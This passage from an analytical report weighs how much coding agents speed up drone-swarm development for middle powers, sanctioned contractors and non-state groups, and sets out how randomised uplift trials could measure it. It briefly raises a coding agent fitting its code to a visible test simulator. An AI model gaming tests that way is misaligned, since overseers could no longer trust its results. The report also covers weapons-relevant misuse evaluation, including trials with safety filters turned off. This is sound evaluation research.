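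The demonstration took place within six months of the project's start, and the two companies expect to spend another twelve months developing the system further, with trials in mid-2027. A coding agent could probably shorten the work before the demonstration more than the work after it, which depends on soldiers and vehicles being available. Some obstacles aren't technical. Michael Irwin, a co-founder of Breaker, told Defense News that voice control of the Boxer itself, including its turret, was feasible but faced "a whole lot of cultural barriers".

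A middle power like Australia may save more time with a language model than a superpower does. It can buy an existing vehicle and existing drones, so most of the remaining work may be software. In the 36-month example, a 1.46-fold speed-up in software work saved nearly seven months when software took up 60% of the schedule. It saved half as much when software took up 30%, which might be the share for a country that also has to design its own aircraft and build factories.

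A small country may also have too few people to review the extra code. Still, a state that already has drones and a place to fly them seems best able to use faster coding to develop a swarm sooner.

Middle powers are vulnerable because they usually depend on models from another country. As an American ally, Australia can buy the best closed models, but a supplier or its government could change the terms. Anthropic's break with the Pentagon shows how quickly a commercial relationship can end. If that happened, Australia could switch to an open-weight model, losing about four months of progress in models plus the time its engineers need to set up the new one.

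### Small contractors under sanctions

A sanctioned state can download the same open-weight models as Australia, but it may find it harder to buy the processors that run them. China's experience suggests that export bans don't always keep the chips out. The United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 chip to China in September 2022. Reuters nevertheless found 35 patent applications from the two years before its report in which academics at military-linked universities referred to the A100, compared with 15 that cited Huawei's substitute. Reuters could not determine whether the universities had bought the chips before the ban.

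Running a finished model as a coding agent for a small team takes far fewer chips than training a leading model, and the team can rent those chips, as the Russian freelancers did. Nvidia told Reuters that reusing small quantities of old chips "doesn't enable anything new", which may be true of training but is less reassuring about coding agents.

Those freelancers could have used an open-weight model for their coding as well, but they used Claude, apparently because they found it better or more convenient. However, they are only one team, and their state funding is unverified, so their choice is weak evidence about Russia as a whole.

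Small firms can also be important to a state that has large ones. Private companies won most of the PLA's contracts for DeepSeek tools. Cheung and Lau think this may be because private companies react faster than state-owned ones. CSET believes the PLA publishes unusually specific requests to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional arms industry. A coding agent might let a small company bid for a three-month contract that it would otherwise turn down. If the work is good, the state gets more suppliers to choose from.

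However, a coding agent can make an impressive demonstration cheaper to build without making the product better. Russia has strong engineers at its institutes and arms companies who could tell whether a contractor's coordination code will survive lost messages and crashed drones. A ministry that doesn't have such engineers test the code could pay several freelance teams for software that works only on the teams' own simulators. For a state that relies on small contractors, the gain from language models therefore depends partly on how well the state can judge the contractors' work.

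### A group with few engineers

The rocket cell in northern Yemen is the closest public example of a non-state developer, although it may belong to the Houthis, who run most of the area like a government. There seems to be no public evidence that a non-state group has developed a true drone swarm with a language model's help.

Such a group could gain the most from a closed model because it has the fewest alternatives. It can download an open-weight model, but someone has to install it, find processors and a reliable power supply, and keep it running. For a group with nobody who can do this, the practical gap could be much longer than four months. The Yemeni cell is in a better position because it has an offline toolkit, even if it never gets a model comparable to Claude.

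The same lack of engineers makes a model's mistakes more damaging, because they are harder to catch. Researchers at a Chinese military academy can list the faults they see in DeepSeek, and an experienced control engineer might notice that a coding agent has assumed perfect radio links. A group that used a model because it had no such engineer may not know what to check. It could test its code in a simulator, but if the same model helped write the simulator, both could contain the same wrong assumption.

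## How the uplift could be measured

Any ranking of which states gain most from language models depends on estimates of how well each would do without them, and so far those estimates are mostly guesses. An experiment could replace some of the guesses with measurements, but it would be expensive and its results would soon be out of date.

### Three scores instead of one

A capability score measures what a model can do alone. To calculate uplift, researchers also need to know how well people do with and without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring harmful uplift, calls for AI companies to publish all three scores and the ratios between them. Anthropic's drone tests give only the models' own scores.

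A model can score well and add little, or score badly and add a lot, as in this invented example:

| Task | Model alone | Engineers alone | Engineers with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune a flight controller | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Find out why a formation breaks up | 10% | 30% | 55% |

The model is far better at tuning the controller than at solving the formation fault, but it raises the engineers' success rate at tuning by only 5 percentage points, because they could usually do that already. It raises their success rate on the formation fault by 25 points. It rarely solves that problem alone, but it may suggest causes the engineers hadn't considered.

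An Amazon study of far more dangerous weapons found a gap of this kind. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had people with little scientific training write attack plans as an exercise, some using a model and others using only internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. By one measure, the model's instructions reached an expert's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

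Gupta and colleagues defined "material" in advance as a statistically significant difference that was also large enough to matter. Researchers running a swarm study would need to do the same, or each side could pick its standard after seeing the results. Of the four standards for meaningful help, a trial could directly measure time saved and new capability. It could provide little evidence about how many governments start programmes or about the military balance.

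### A biology trial with 153 novices

The best-documented precedent is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked on their own for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus.

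The main outcome was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In growing cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a very large help. This analysis deserves less weight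 because the researchers chose it only after low completion rates had weakened the one they had planned.

During the trial, participants with models came to think the models helped less than they had believed in week two, while participants without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

A model can do very well on written biology tests and still make no detectable difference to whether a novice finishes the practical work, so a drone-swarm trial has to include real flights. It should also record progress at each step, because a count of successes alone discards most of the information when few people succeed.

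The size of the effect doesn't carry over to state engineers, who are experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may fail to notice when a model is wrong or may not know what to ask next. An expert could get more out of the same answer but also needs less help, so it is unclear whether the uplift for state engineers would be larger or smaller. Laboratory work also differs from writing software. Much of the skill is manual, and a person has to carry out each of the model's instructions, whereas a coding agent can run its own program and read the error message. The models in the trial were also more than a year old by late 2026.

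### Two teams and a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is closer to the subject but much smaller. Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, one with Claude and one without, and gave each team a four-legged robot for a day. The teams had to connect to the robot's sensors, write a program to steer it and get it to fetch a beach ball without human control. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

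Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and getting usable data from its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong information online and gave up on the easiest method too early. Claude's help with connections matters for swarms because connecting poorly documented hardware is a large part of the work. The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code, some of which Anthropic considered a distraction.

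Each group had only one team, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from Claude rather than the people. The organisers also gave the team without Claude a hint after watching it struggle, which probably made the gap smaller. But all eight people used Claude every day at work, so the four without it had just lost a familiar tool. Anthropic thinks the gap would have been narrower among people less used to AI.

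The result was out of date within a year. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's steps. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took under ten minutes, compared with about three hours for the team with Claude and six for the team without. It couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back, which neither human team had managed either. A new trial with the same tasks would therefore find very large uplift on connecting the robot but leave the uplift on fetching the ball unknown.

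### A field to map with several drones

A swarm trial could use a civil task, so that volunteers don't have to build a weapon and the organisers can publish everything. Each team of three robotics engineers would get four small drones, a free autopilot and a simulator. They would have to write software that makes the drones photograph a whole field without colliding. If one drone landed early, the others would have to share out the rest of its area. Without that requirement, each drone could fly a fixed route without coordinating with the others.

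The experiment randomly assigns each team to one of three groups. The first has ordinary tools (search engines, manuals and published code) but no language model. The second has the same tools plus an open-weight model. The third has the same tools plus a frontier model, one of the most capable commercial models. Both models run inside the same coding agent, because the software around a model can greatly change its results.

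The lottery has to assign whole teams, because an engineer with a model would share its advice with a teammate who wasn't supposed to have it. Every engineer should also get the same short training in using AI beforehand, as Hong and colleagues' participants did. The organisers would then measure four outcomes:

- **Time to a working simulation:** the hours a team works before its code maps at least 95% of the field in nine out of ten simulated runs.
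- **Time to a working flight:** the hours it works before the drones do the same outdoors, twice in a row.
- **Test flights:** the number of outdoor flights it needs to get there.
- **Failures under lost messages:** the share of simulated missions that end in a collision or a gap in the map when the organisers delete some of the drones' messages, both singly and in bursts.

The official simulated runs should use a simulator that the teams can't inspect, or a coding agent might fit the code to the test. The flight judges shouldn't know which tools a team had.

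Supporters and sceptics should write down their predictions before the trial starts. If software is the main obstacle to swarms, a model should make the first outdoor success come much sooner. If the main obstacle is field testing, a model should save time until the simulation works and almost none afterwards. It would be good evidence for the sceptics if the group with a frontier model got its simulation working in half the time but needed as many test flights as the other groups. If that group also needed only half as many flights, the sceptics would have trouble explaining the result.

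Getting engineers to work without AI may be the hardest part. In METR's follow-up trial of developer productivity, one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. A team facing a month without AI might leave, and if the least patient teams drop out of only one group, the lottery no longer makes the groups comparable. Hong and colleagues counted people who dropped out as failures in their main analysis, which keeps the groups intact but treats impatience as a lack of ability.

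Participants who stay in the comparison group may cheat by using commercial AI after hours. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests of AI models, notes this risk and adds that a bonus for good results gives them a reason to cheat. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run trials with language models. The interviewees' remedies include supplying computers that block AI sites and offering an amnesty at the end of the trial, so that participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

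### How many teams a trial needs

The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and to want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). Suppose that 30% of teams without a model get the drones to map the field outdoors within the time limit, and that 50% would with one. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for those two rates, the number of teams in each group has to be

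$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 90.2, so each group needs 91 teams.

Measuring time takes fewer teams, because an exact number of hours contains more information than a yes or no. Times vary by ratios more than by fixed amounts, so statisticians work with their logarithms. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of log-time between teams with the same tools. To detect a cut of 30%, each group needs

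$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, s^2}{(\ln 0.7)^2}$$

With $s$ at 0.5, that comes to 31 teams. At that value, if the typical team takes 100 hours, about two thirds of teams take between 61 and 165. If two teams had identical tools, one would still take at least twice as long as the other in about a third of cases, so the gap between the two teams in Project Fetch could easily have been chance.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes, among its 33 recommendations, a significance level of 0.5% rather than 5% for new claims about cause and effect. The stricter level would matter in the mapping trial, where four outcomes and three pairs of groups make twelve comparisons. If these were independent and no model had any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46% at the 5% level and 6% at the 0.5% level. The organisers could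 also avoid most of the problem by naming one main comparison in advance, such as time to a working flight with the frontier model and with ordinary tools.

| Difference to detect | Teams per group at 5% | Teams per group at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises from 30% to 50% | 91 | 154 |
| Time falls by 30% | 31 | 53 |
| Time falls by 15% | 149 | 253 |
| Time falls by 7.5% | 640 | 1,085 |

The last row is roughly the gap between an open-weight model that makes the work 1.35 times faster and a commercial one that makes it 1.46 times faster, the figures used earlier for a 36-month programme. A trial of realistic size could therefore show whether language models help, but it could not show whether withholding one company's model would make much difference unless the gap between the two models were large.

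All these numbers depend on guesses made before the trial. Hong and colleagues planned theirs assuming that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would succeed, and both guesses were far too high. If only 5% of swarm teams succeeded without a model and 10% with one, each group would need 432 teams. If $s$ were 0.8, the 31 teams would become 79. A pilot with half a dozen teams per group would be a cheap way to check whether the guesses are wildly wrong.

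Some teams would never get the drones to work, so they would have no finishing time. Leaving them out would make a tool look better if it led weak teams to give up. The usual solution is to count these teams as unfinished at the deadline and compare the share of each group that has succeeded by each day.

### Wages, drones and field time

With 31 teams in each of three groups, the trial needs 279 engineers. If each engineer works as long as Hong and colleagues' participants did, 39 four-hour sessions or 156 hours, wages would come to about $6.5 million at METR's higher pay rate of $150 an hour and $2.2 million at its lower rate of $50. With 91 teams per group, the trial needs 819 engineers, and wages would come to $19 million at the higher rate.

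Finding that many engineers would be hard. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants, and robotics engineers who can take a month off work are scarcer than undergraduates. One of their interviewees had wanted lawyers for a study of legal work but settled for law students because lawyers' time cost too much. A swarm trial might also have to settle for robotics students.

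Field time is another limit. If each of 93 teams makes 20 test flights that take half an hour each, including preparation, one field would be busy for about 116 eight-hour days, not counting delays for rain. The organisers would also have to pay for drones, repairs, insurance and safety pilots.

Each team could do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Comparing a team with itself removes much of the variation between teams. If log completion times on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6 across teams, the study could detect a 30% cut in completion time with about 15 teams, instead of 62 split between two groups. However, a team that uses the model first keeps what it has learned, which makes the later task without the model easier and the model's help look smaller.

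In a study by Gupta and colleagues, some people wrote a plan without the model and improved it with the model the next day. This tests how much the model helps with existing work, which is probably closer to what an established swarm programme wants than help with starting from nothing. But nobody spent a second day improving a plan without the model, so any improvement could be partly due to the extra day.

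*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against building a study around a single yes-or-no test. It recommends recording many measurements at each stage and observing how people use the AI. This is good advice for a first swarm study, since an account of where ten teams got stuck might be more useful than a statistically significant result that nobody can explain. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether the average effect is large enough to justify a restriction, because ten teams can't give a reliable average. A larger trial could estimate the average reliably and also show where teams got stuck, if it kept their code, flight logs and conversations with the model.

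### Four other methods

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert estimates | A quick figure for any programme, even a secret one | Whether the figure is right |
| Coding misuse cases by stage and readiness level | What developers used a model for and how far the work got | How far they would have got without it |
| Comparing programmes before and after they adopt AI | How long real projects take, including delays outside the software | How much of the change the model caused |
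| Classified trials | How much a model helps real weapons engineers | Anything that outsiders can check |

Experts have a poor record of estimating uplift. Before the biology trial, specialists and forecasters with strong contest records predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them, but the group with models did slightly worse than the group without. Experts may do better if asked about things they have seen themselves, such as how many months of their last project went into software or how many flights it took to find a fault. An analyst can combine their answers using Amdahl's law and show which number affects the result most.

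Anthropic has already coded its weapons cases by their place on the systems engineering V and by technology readiness level. The method would be more useful if two people coded the same records independently and noted each team's starting level as well as the level it reached. A team that starts at level 4 and gets to 5 may already have had most of the knowledge. The levels also aren't equal steps, so a gain of two levels could take a month at the bottom of the scale and years near the top.

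Coding Anthropic's published cases can't correct for how they were selected. In one biology case, the company also estimated the uplift, judging that two of its weaker models had given limited and mostly clerical help to a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with them. This is still an expert estimate, though it is based on unusually good records.

A ban could in theory serve as an experiment, since the team loses access to Claude on a date it didn't choose. If the team's work slowed sharply afterwards, that would show the model had mattered. But the company can't observe the team after the ban, so an intelligence agency would have to provide evidence of what happened next.

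Before-and-after comparisons use real programmes, but they can be badly misleading. The group that flew eight drones eleven weeks into the 2026 contract started with mature software. Someone who compared that flight with Britain's earlier 18-month, 20-drone project without accounting for this might conclude that language models had made the work seven times faster.

A better version compares programmes that get AI at different times. Suppose one set of teams receives coding agents in January, and the time they need to integrate a new sensor falls from 20 weeks to 14. Over the same months, teams still waiting for the tools improve from 20 weeks to 17, perhaps because a better simulator came out. The agents' estimated effect is then three weeks, not six. Companies often introduce new tools in phases, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a big and underused opportunity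 for researchers. A defence ministry could do the same with its contractors at little extra cost, choosing the order by lottery, but it would probably not share the results.

### What a classified trial could add

A defence laboratory could test its own weapons engineers on realistic work, with their usual tools and a model's safety filters turned off, which no public trial can do. Government AI security institutes could contribute their experience with uplift studies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Britain's institute already defines these as tests of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world.

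A British laboratory can measure the effect of language models on British engineers, but to estimate how much a rival gains, it has to guess how the rival's engineers differ in skill, tools and permission to use foreign software. The laboratory may also have too few swarm specialists for a trial with 31 teams in each group, and taking them off their projects for a month would delay the ministry's priority programmes.

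Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell a good study from a bad one. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee complained that when companies do report a trial, they often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. A government also has reasons to release only some results. Rivals would learn from a finding of large uplift that the tools are worth having, and a finding of small uplift could weaken the case for export controls.

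A laboratory could reduce this suspicion without revealing the weapon by publishing the study's design before the trial and, afterwards, the number of teams, the estimated effect and its margin of error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports also make clear how large an effect the study could have missed. Outsiders still couldn't repeat the work, but it would be harder for the laboratory to hide an unwelcome result or call a weak study reassuring.

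### New models and military work

A mapping trial would take most of a year from recruitment to the last flight, and better models would come out in the meantime. Two came out during the eight-week biology trial, and Hong and colleagues let participants use them. That is realistic, but the result then describes a mixture of models. A model can also change without a new name. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests while the team was still preparing its study.

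The organisers can preserve an open-weight model by storing a copy. For a commercial model, they need the company to promise to keep one version running. The result will then be precise, but engineers may have stopped using that model by the time the result is published. Repeating the frontier group with 31 new teams would cost another $2.2 million in wages at the higher rate. The old comparison group might also be out of date, because free simulators and published code improve too.

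People also get better at using AI. An interviewee from an AI company said that a complete novice might show little uplift at first and do much better after six months of practice. So a trial can accurately measure how much a model helps engineers now and still understate how much the same model will help them next year.

A civil mapping trial could overstate how much models help weapons engineers, who may have only an older open-weight model on a closed network and whose requests commercial models may refuse. It could also understate the help, because a military project involves far more documents, interfaces and tests than a month of mapping a field, and coding agents may save more time on those. The trial would also cover only one kind of task, dividing up a field. Even if models made no difference to that, they might still help a great deal with recognising objects in camera images or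 connecting an unfamiliar radio.
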